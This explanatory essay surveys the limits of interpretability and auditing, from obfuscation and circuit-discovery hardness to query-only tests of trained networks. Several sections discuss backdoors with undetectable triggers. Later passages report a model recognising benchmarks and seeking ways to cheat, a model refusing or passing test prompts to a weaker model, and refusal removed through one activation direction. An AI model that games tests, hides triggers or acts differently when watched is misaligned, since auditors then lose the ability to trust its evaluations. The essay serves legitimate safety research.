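Alex then noticed that the layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, and guessed that the network computed a hash function. He compared its internal values with several standard hashes and found that they matched MD5, an older function that condenses data to 128 bits. He then matched groups of neurons to MD5's variables and traced an unintended bug to the first seven layers.

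None of this gave Alex a way to run MD5 backwards. He found the input by guessing, which worked because the designers had chosen two English words and left hints about it. A list of 10,000 words, which gives 100 million pairs, was too short, but a longer list contained the answer. If the designers had used 16 random bytes, Alex would have faced 2^128 possibilities, even though he knew exactly what the network did.

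*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) gives a similar example, a network that computes g^x modulo a prime p. With g = 2 and p = 11, the input 6 gives the output 9, because 2^6 = 64 leaves remainder 9 when divided by 11. Working back from 9 to 6 is a discrete logarithm problem, which is easy for a prime this small but which cryptographers believe is hard for suitable large primes. The paper uses the example to support its conjecture that networks become less interpretable as they encode information more efficiently. But the example shows only that the input is hard to work out from the output, even though the function itself can be written on one line.

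Finding an input for a given output can be hard even for a circuit with no secrets, such as a 3-SAT formula.

### What obfuscation can and cannot hide

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same while its code reveals as little as possible. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) studied an ideal version called a virtual black box, in which B could use queries alone to compute anything that B can efficiently compute from the rewritten code. If A could obfuscate a network this way, publishing the weights would give B nothing beyond black-box access.

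Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof uses two programs whose code, even when obfuscated, reveals something that queries don't. Both programs depend on two long secret strings, a and b. The first outputs b on input a, and 0 on everything else. The second runs any program it is given on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Anyone with code for both, even obfuscated code, can feed the first to the second and get 1. Someone limited to queries would have to guess a or b, so they can't tell the first program from one that always outputs 0. A circuit can't take a circuit larger than itself as input, so the full proof uses encryption to pass the first program to the second one gate at a time.

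The final, stronger theorem shows that, for certain functions, B can quickly rebuild A's original source code from any working version, but no efficient method can do so from queries. If factoring is hard, for example, constant-depth threshold circuits can compute some of these functions. These circuits are a kind of shallow network, and anyone who has the weights can recover the original source code, however A disguises them. This is the clearest proof that weights can help, although Barak and colleagues call their functions somewhat contrived.

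A weaker kind of obfuscation may still be possible. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees only that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, (x AND y) OR (x AND z) computes the same function as x AND (y OR z). If A pads the second circuit to the size of the first and obfuscates one of them, B can't tell which one A obfuscated.

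This definition does not guarantee that any particular fact stays hidden. An obfuscator with unlimited time could satisfy it by always returning the first circuit in a list of the smallest ones that compute the function, which would give B the shortest possible description. But *On Quantum Obfuscation* (2016) recounts Goldwasser and Rothblum's proof that indistinguishability obfuscation is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation. Anything B can learn from the obfuscated code, B could also learn from any other circuit of the same size for the same function. So if some circuit for AES with a fixed key hides the key, obfuscating a circuit of the same size for the same function will hide it too.

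Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, constructed such an obfuscator from four assumptions. Two of them, the hardness of learning with errors (LWE) and the existence of local pseudorandom generators, also support hardness results for neural networks. The third is that noisy linear equations modulo a large prime are hard to solve. The fourth is a relative of the Diffie–Hellman assumption for special elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer would break it. All four must hold even against attacks that take somewhat longer than polynomial time.

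Indistinguishability obfuscation would also limit the ideal kind, virtual black-box obfuscation. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) showed in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all circuits, no pseudorandom function family has a virtual black box that stays secure when B holds certain extra information, which need not depend on the key.

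### Detecting a hidden trigger

A designer can build a hidden rule into a network's weights. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that in some cases no efficient method can tell the altered network from a clean one, even with access to the weights. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a four-step game in which the defender has the easier task of judging one input at a time.

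1. An attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a function f from a known class.
2. A trigger x* is a random draw from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must decide which. The defender sees the function's full code.

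The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could choose f and f* symmetrically, and the defender could do no better than guess.

If a class is efficiently learnable, the defender can win efficiently whenever ε is small enough. The defender labels random inputs with the function received, trains a predictor on them, and compares the predictor's output on the suspect input with the function's. The training set must be small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ. The predictor then learns f even if the defender holds f*, and a mismatch suggests a trigger. If ε is one in a million, a set of 200,000 samples contains no altered inputs at least 80% of the time. A majority vote over about 920 separately trained predictors reduces the risk of error from sets that do contain altered inputs to 1%.

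Reading a function's code can take much less computation than learning the function. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, following branches to a leaf that gives the output. When inputs are uniformly random, Christiano and colleagues' defender checks only the depth of the leaf that x* reaches. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. Suppose x* reached shallower leaves in both f and f*. Those two paths would check at most 38 bits in total, and f and f* would give different outputs on every input that matched x* on those bits. The functions would then differ on at least 2^−38 of inputs. So if ε is smaller than that, x* must reach a deep leaf in at least one of the trees. Because x* was chosen at random, it almost never reaches a deep leaf in f, so a deep leaf indicates that the defender holds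 f*.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no such method works for all polynomial-size circuits. Christiano and colleagues prove that under these assumptions no efficient defender does noticeably better than a coin flip. In the proof, f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function and f* differs from it only on the trigger. Obfuscation hides the fact that the code treats one input differently. The defender can see the output on the trigger but can't tell that it is wrong, because the correct bit looks random without the original key.

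Some classes of functions are hard to learn but easy to defend. In a large family of random functions, any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find an f* close enough to f. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that if one-way functions exist, some efficiently computable class also has both properties.

### Finding the neurons that matter

Interpretability researchers often look for a small group of neurons that produces a particular behaviour. They call this group a circuit, but we call it a subnetwork here to avoid confusion with the hidden circuit C. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard such searches are when all the weights of a standard feedforward network are known. The table gives some of their results.

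| What B wants to find | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A subnetwork of limited size that gives the same output on its own | NP-complete | Complete for a higher level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| A limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A limited number of neurons that produce a chosen output when B copies in their values from another input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
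| The number of subnetworks of limited size that give the same output | As hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula | At least as hard as that |
| Neurons that respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another | Polynomial time | Open |
| A subnetwork that gives the same output, and one neuron it cannot lose | Polynomial time | Open |

An earlier paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024), sketches a proof for the first row. It starts from the problem of finding a group of people in a social network who all know each other, which is NP-complete when the size of the group is part of the question. The neural network has one neuron for each person and one for each friendship, plus an input neuron and an output neuron. To find four people who all know each other, B needs a subnetwork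 with six active friendship neurons, each of which depends on the neurons for its two people. Six friendships involve only four people exactly when all four know each other, so a subnetwork of 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 neurons is enough if and only if such a group exists.

The first three searches stay hard in shallow networks, and B can't reliably get close to the smallest answer either. But the last search in the table is easy. B can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting subnetwork gives the right output, but removing that neuron again would change it. B can also find such a subnetwork by binary search, which takes about 20 runs for a million neurons, provided that removing all of them changes the output. The subnetwork may contain many unnecessary neurons.

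Adolfi and colleagues use this difference to explain the mixed record of existing tools. Conmy and colleagues' 2023 method deletes components whose removal has little effect. It runs in polynomial time, so it probably can't solve the hard searches, but it is well suited to the easy one. A subnetwork it finds may match the full network on the test inputs but fail on others.

The problem in the proof is hard because it asks for the smallest subnetwork. B can easily see what every neuron in the friendship example does. Even a complete list of the relevant neurons would not explain what they compute together, so these theorems cover only one part of understanding a network.

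### Seeing the code that generates the data

In complexity theory, Goldberg and colleagues define "white-box learning" as learning with access to the code of a sampler, a program that generates labelled examples. Unlike someone who has a network's weights, the learner gets no code for labelling a given input. Suppose the sampler picks two large primes, outputs their product as x, and gives a middle bit of the smaller prime as the label. Anyone can run it to produce correct examples, but predicting the label of a given x may require factoring x.

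The learner must do almost as well as the best possible predictor, however slow that predictor is. This is feasible for every efficient sampler if and only if there are no auxiliary-input one-way functions. These are families of functions f_z, with a public parameter z, such that every efficient inverter fails on some values of z. Assuming that ordinary one-way functions exist is stronger, because there may be no efficient way to find the hard values of z in an auxiliary-input family.

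For one direction, suppose every such family can be inverted. The learner treats the sampler's code as z. Given x, it looks for random choices that would have made the sampler output x and reruns the sampler on them to get a label. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote of the labels.

For the converse, auxiliary-input one-way functions give pseudorandom generators with a public parameter. A sampler can run such a generator and return the first few bits as x and the next bit as the label. A predictor with unlimited time beats guessing, so a successful white-box learner must also beat guessing, which would break the generator. Goldberg and colleagues leave open whether the equivalence still holds when the learner only has to compete with circuits of a fixed polynomial size.

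*On White-Box Learning and Public-Key Encryption* (Liu, Mazor and Pass, 2024) compares learning with and without the sampler's code. It restricts the problem to instances whose descriptions a compressor with unlimited time could shorten only slightly more than a fast one could. The restricted problem is hard from samples alone if and only if one-way functions exist, and hard with the sampler's code if and only if public-key encryption exists.

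A function that stays hard to learn even when the sampler's code is public can be used for public-key encryption. One person publishes a sampler that produces inputs x with their labels, and keeps private a circuit that computes the labels. A correspondent runs the sampler, keeps the label as a shared secret, and sends back only x. The publisher can compute the label from x, but an eavesdropper would have to learn the function. In Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not, access to the sampler's code would therefore make some otherwise infeasible learning problems feasible, at least at infinitely many input sizes.

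Anyone with a trained network's weights can run the network to label any input, so these theorems don't make prediction hard for that person. The theorems apply to someone who knows exactly how the training data was generated but doesn't have the trained network.

### Does ordinary training hide anything?

Most of these obstacles come from worst cases or deliberate design, and ordinary training isn't designed to obfuscate. Christiano and colleagues agree that training is unlikely to produce the construction in their proof. That construction also contains a pseudorandom function, which training from labels alone cannot produce. But they find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in the informal sense of being hard to read.

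Training might make networks hard to read by packing information tightly, even if nobody hides anything on purpose. Marshall and Kirchner found that the middle layers of an image network stored information less redundantly than its early and late layers, but that no layer was packed as tightly as possible. Randomly switching off more neurons during training made the encoding more redundant. These measurements show that training affects how tightly a network packs information, but not that tighter packing makes its algorithm harder to understand.

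Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know little about which instances arise in practice. They accept that trained networks could have structure that makes the searches easy, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They cite search methods that disagree with each other or find subnetworks that fail on new inputs. This is weak evidence of hardness, because a poor method can also fail on easy instances.

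Researchers have also had at least one clear success, though with a simple rule and a small network. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes an image network trained on a secret labelling rule. The label was 1 if an image was very close to or very far from a particular target image, and 0 otherwise. Researchers recovered the rule from the network's internals, where they found detectors for the target image and "anti-detectors" for its opposite.

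The Jane Street puzzle shows that a person can understand even a cryptographic function from a network's weights if nobody has scrambled them. Alex had an advantage, though, because MD5 is a published algorithm that he could recognise and test. A trained network may use a method that nobody has written down. For permuted congruential generators, researchers have identified only parts of the method that transformers learn.

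B may also have more than the finished weights. Christiano and colleagues are interested in AI systems that might behave well in training and badly elsewhere, and developers of such systems have the training data and a record of the whole training process. In the game that the defender cannot win, a defender who had the original key could easily spot the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying games in which the defender knows more about how the function was made, to see whether defence becomes feasible.

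## What input-output tests can establish about a trained model

Outside auditors often have no access to a model's weights or training records, so they can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The three views differ on how much auditors can learn this way. If the hardness results apply to trained networks, B may query a model indefinitely and never work out what it computes. If training produces only computations that B can also learn, B can train a copy on the model's answers. If chosen queries reveal the weights of ordinary networks, B could in principle learn everything about the model.

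Checking a proposed explanation of a model's outputs takes little computation, but finding one may be infeasible. Ruling out rare behaviour can take more tests than anyone could run. No number of tests can identify the mechanism inside a model if another mechanism would give the same outputs.

### Checking a proposed explanation

Suppose someone gives B a circuit and claims that it agrees with the model on more than 99% of inputs. B can test the claim by comparing the two outputs on random inputs. A circuit with an error rate of 1% or more would agree with the model on all m samples with probability at most 0.99^m, which drops below 5% at m = 299. So if the outputs agree on 299 samples, B can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. To show that it is below ε at the same confidence, B needs about 3/ε samples.

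The number of samples B needs doesn't depend on the size of the circuit. Learning a 1,000-gate circuit took about 1.7 million samples in the earlier example because the data had to rule out every bad circuit. Here B tests only one circuit, which somebody must have chosen before seeing the samples. If B tries 1,000 candidates on the same samples and keeps one that fits, any of the bad ones could have fitted by luck, so B needs 986 samples for the same confidence.

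The result covers only the distribution that B sampled, and an explanation with an error rate below 1% can still miss important behavior. For example, suppose a function outputs 0 unless its input begins with six 1s, and computes a pseudorandom function on the inputs that do. The explanation "it always outputs 0" is wrong on only about 1 in 128 uniformly random inputs, so it meets the 99% standard but misses the only part of the function that is hard to learn. B could expose the mistake by testing only inputs that begin with six 1s, but would have to think of doing that.

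### Finding an explanation

Since checking an explanation takes little computation, B can look for one by guessing and testing, as the language-model search by Singhal and colleagues does. GPT-5 Thinking had at most five guesses for each task. In one task, the hidden function was the parity of ten secret positions out of 100. There were about 17 trillion possible subsets, yet the chosen program was right on all 10,000 test inputs. When the labels came from the SHA-256 hash of the input, accuracy was 50.1%, no better than chance.

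In this analysis, B needs about ln(2/δ)/p guesses, where p is the probability that a single guess is good and δ is the accepted risk of failure. If one program in a hundred is good, B needs about 370 guesses for 95% confidence. If B is guessing AES keys, p is 2^−128 and B needs more than 10^39 guesses. Checking a guess takes little computation, and about the same amount in both cases.

SHA-256 has no secret key, and a few lines of Python can compute it. If the model had produced the right rule, 20 samples would have been enough to confirm it, with about a one-in-a-million chance of a coincidental match. The difficulty was finding which function to try, because the labels contained no clue.

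Puzzles that are less cryptographic show the same gap. *Visual Cipher Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on puzzles that they must decode from images. Telling the agents the hidden rule raised their accuracy from 12.2% to 51.1%. On tasks where they otherwise had to infer the rule from a few examples, accuracy rose from zero to 85.2%.

### Regularities B can find without an explanation

In Vaintrob's account of the game, B can learn some statistical regularities even when B cannot recover C. The simplest is how often the output is 1. About 18,400 random samples are enough to estimate this share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. B can also look for low-degree correlations, which are between the output and the parity of a few inputs. With 100 inputs, there are 5,051 parities of at most two inputs, and about 9,800 random samples are enough to estimate all of these correlations to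 within 0.05.

Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how few queries it takes to tell functions that have some property from functions that are far from having it. The classic example is the linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld. B picks two random inputs x and y and checks whether

C(x) XOR C(y) = C(x XOR y),

where x XOR y combines the two inputs bit by bit. A parity always passes. A function that differs from every parity on at least a share ε of inputs fails with probability at least ε. So 299 passes in a row show with 95% confidence that C is within 1% of some parity. That takes 897 queries whether C has 100 inputs or a million, while finding out which parity it is takes about one query per input.

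B can also test whether C depends on only k of its inputs, by choosing new random values for a block of inputs and seeing whether the output changes. Eric Blais showed in 2009 that the number of queries needed grows only slightly faster than k and doesn't depend on the total number of inputs.

An efficient tester finds none of these regularities in a pseudorandom function f_k. On a truly random function, about half the outputs are 1, changing any input bit changes the output about half the time, and the linearity test fails about half the time. The output also has practically no correlation with the parity of any few input bits. An efficient test can't give noticeably different results on f_k, because it would then distinguish f_k from a random function, which the definition of pseudorandomness rules out.

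So queries can't even show whether a small circuit exists. AES with a fixed key has a circuit of about 109,000 gates, while nearly every random function of 128 bits needs an astronomically large one. If AES is pseudorandom, no feasible test can distinguish it from a random function. An auditor who finds no pattern in a model's outputs therefore can't conclude that the model has no simple mechanism. Finding a pattern proves that the function isn't pseudorandom, but part of it may still be hard to recover, as in the example with six 1s.

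### Language models as investigators

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4o can reverse-engineer a black box. They gave it between 2 and 100 random observations of hidden programs, formal languages and equations. Its scores stopped improving after about ten observations, while those of Bayesian inference algorithms kept rising. GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own queries. It did less well when it received those same queries and answers as a ready-made list, so the benefit came partly from testing its own hypotheses.

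*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 96 black boxes, including ciphers, mechanical systems and Boolean circuits, and allowed 10 or 20 queries for each. For the circuits, the models saw the output of every gate. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored above 70% on most of the easy black boxes and about 40% on most of the hard ones. Three other models did about as well when they received all the answers after their last query as when they received each answer before the next query, so they made little use of earlier answers to choose later queries.

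*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reported a much harder test with newer models. Six AI agents had six hours per attempt to rebuild a hidden hardware circuit by setting its input pins and reading its outputs. Each of the 18 circuits had between 3,700 and 619,000 cells (small groups of gates). The circuits also had internal memory, so an output could depend on earlier inputs.

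When the agents knew little more than the number and width of the pins, 12.0% of their attempts passed every hidden test. When they also knew the circuit's purpose and the role of each pin, 14.8% did. All the successes in the harder setting came from Claude Opus 5.5, which succeeded in 14 of its 36 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in 12 of 36. Eight of the circuits were not fully rebuilt by any agent.

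In that setting, both models rebuilt a chip for Camellia, a block cipher, in every attempt. This doesn't conflict with the hardness theorem. Camellia is a published design that the models may have recognised. A cipher chip also normally takes its key as an input, so unlike in the AES version of the game, there was no secret key to find.

Many failures came from poorly chosen tests. Gou and colleagues found that agents mostly confirmed ordinary behaviour and rarely built cases on which two competing explanations would differ. Agents that made more use of the pins did no better. On an Ethernet circuit, all four of GPT-6 Astra's attempts scored above 99%, but all failed on responses to address requests. In one attempt, the agent had run 26 experiments of its own and found no mismatch. Even if those had been random samples, 26 agreements would show only that the error rate was below about 11%.

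Good predictions don't guarantee a good explanation. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tested 11 models in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. The strongest passed about half the worlds, and the model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) required models to state an altered law correctly and support it with evidence from their own experiments. GPT-6 Astra did both in 16.7% of cases. Claude Opus 5 stated the right law almost as often as Astra, but never with enough evidence.

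These scores measure the skill of particular models on a limited budget, so a failure is weak evidence that a task is infeasible. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 passed the Ethernet cases that GPT-6 Astra failed, and did so in all four of its attempts.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

Suppose a model misbehaves on a single input that comes up with probability 2^−64. The chance of hitting it in a billion random tests is about

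10^9 × 2^−64 ≈ 5 × 10^−11,

or one in 18 billion. For a 95% chance of seeing it even once, B would need about 3 × 2^64 tests, which would take 1.75 million years at a million tests a second.

If n random tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same evaluation. Even a few dozen trials would be enough to show a clear improvement. But zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 10,000 trials with a rate of up to about 0.03%.

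Choosing the inputs helps B if inputs close to the trigger have some visible effect, because B can then approach the trigger step by step. If the trigger works like a password, each query rules out only one guess. Training a copy doesn't help, because B's training data would almost certainly not contain the trigger. Recovering the weights would help, because the copy would also misbehave on the trigger, but B would still have to find the trigger. The extraction attacks also work only on small networks.

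With ordinary software, the source code shows which parts the tests have missed. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) had an AI agent write tests for 200 programs and measured how much of the code the tests ran. For the PHP interpreter, the new tests ran 62% of the lines and the developers' own tests ran 65%, so each set would have missed any bug in the lines it didn't run, which were more than a third of the code. Measuring coverage this way can't show which parts of a neural network are untested, because the network carries out nearly the same operations on every input.

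### Different mechanisms, same behaviour

B can test an XOR circuit on all four possible inputs and still not know how it computes XOR. The four-gate circuit from the first example computes it as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), but another circuit could use (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). The two circuits produce different internal values but the same output on every input.

| a, b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | Output of both circuits |
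|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general lower bound on the number of tests needed to confirm a claim about a system. The bound depends on D, the average information per test that separates the true system from the most similar system for which the claim is false. Any procedure that is sure to confirm the claim when it is true, and confirms it wrongly with probability at most α, needs at least ln(1/α)/D tests on average. For the claim that a perfect explanation has an error rate below 1%, D is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01005. With α = 0.05 the bound is about 298 tests, so the 299-sample check is close to the minimum. For the claim that a circuit computes XOR in the first way, D is zero because the second circuit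 gives identical results on every test, so no number of tests is enough.

Two small noisy networks, one with units that feed back into each other and one with units in a one-way chain, can have exactly the same input-output behaviour at a fixed delay. Tests at that delay can't tell them apart, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the correct network after about 17 trials.

Training also produces different mechanisms for the same behaviour. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to track the parity of a sequence of bits, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. To find the smallest group of units that carried the parity in each network, they replaced units' values with those from another input and checked whether the output changed to match that input's parity. The smallest group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

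Extraction attacks recover weights from outputs by assuming a ReLU network and using real-valued inputs to find its kinks, the points where its slope changes abruptly. Tests on only the four inputs of XOR can't locate these kinks, and infinitely many networks fit the results, so the attacks don't contradict the points above.

Even someone who has the whole network may not be able to identify a single explanation. In a toy experiment in 2026, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons on XOR and searched through all its subnetworks. Several gave the right answer on all four inputs, and many of these were not contained in one another. The researchers then compared the subnetworks' outputs with the full network's on noisy inputs and on distant ones such as (0, 10), but could not choose between the two best candidates. When they trained the network without noise, one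 candidate did better on noisy inputs and another on distant ones. These comparisons used only inputs and outputs, but looking at internal values may not identify a single explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists 56 formulas for XOR and finds that four fit the internal neurons of the same small network.

### Audits limited to queries

Query-only audits work best for common failures on a known distribution. The 3/n bound holds for any model, so the auditor needs no theory of how networks work. To get the right distribution, an auditor can sample conversations at random from usage logs and judge each one. If the auditor samples 299 conversations and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the logged conversations contain one. In a log of a billion conversations, nearly ten million could still contain failures.

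Tests that auditors write themselves are less reliable, because a model may recognise them. Snorkel AI (2026) found signs in 49% of trials that Claude Fable 5 knew it was taking a benchmark, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. These signs tended to appear when the model was looking for a way to cheat, such as finding an existing solution. They don't show how the model behaves in ordinary use, but if a model acts differently when it recognises a test, even a perfect score is weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

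Auditors also need to know which model is answering. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8, and even professional testers could not easily tell which model had answered. The developer could fix this access problem by labelling each answer with the name of the model that produced it.

Input-output tests can't rule out a backdoor that someone planted deliberately. If the trigger is a valid digital signature, the auditor can't forge one, so no feasible number of queries will activate the backdoor. Inspecting the weights may not help either, as Goldwasser and colleagues' work on undetectable backdoors shows. For a model trained in good faith, the main risk is failures that are rare in the tests but common in some later use. An auditor can reduce this risk by sampling new test inputs whenever the use changes.

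Some questions about a model's safety also concern its mechanism. A study by He and colleagues examined five language models that refused 65% to 91% of 572 harmful requests. Removing a single direction from each model's internal activations cut the refusal rate to at most 1.4%. The researchers needed no more than 200 queries per model to certify that removing some such direction would stop most refusals, but each query involved changing the model's internal values. An auditor limited to ordinary queries could measure how often these models refuse, but not how easily someone with the weights could stop them from refusing.
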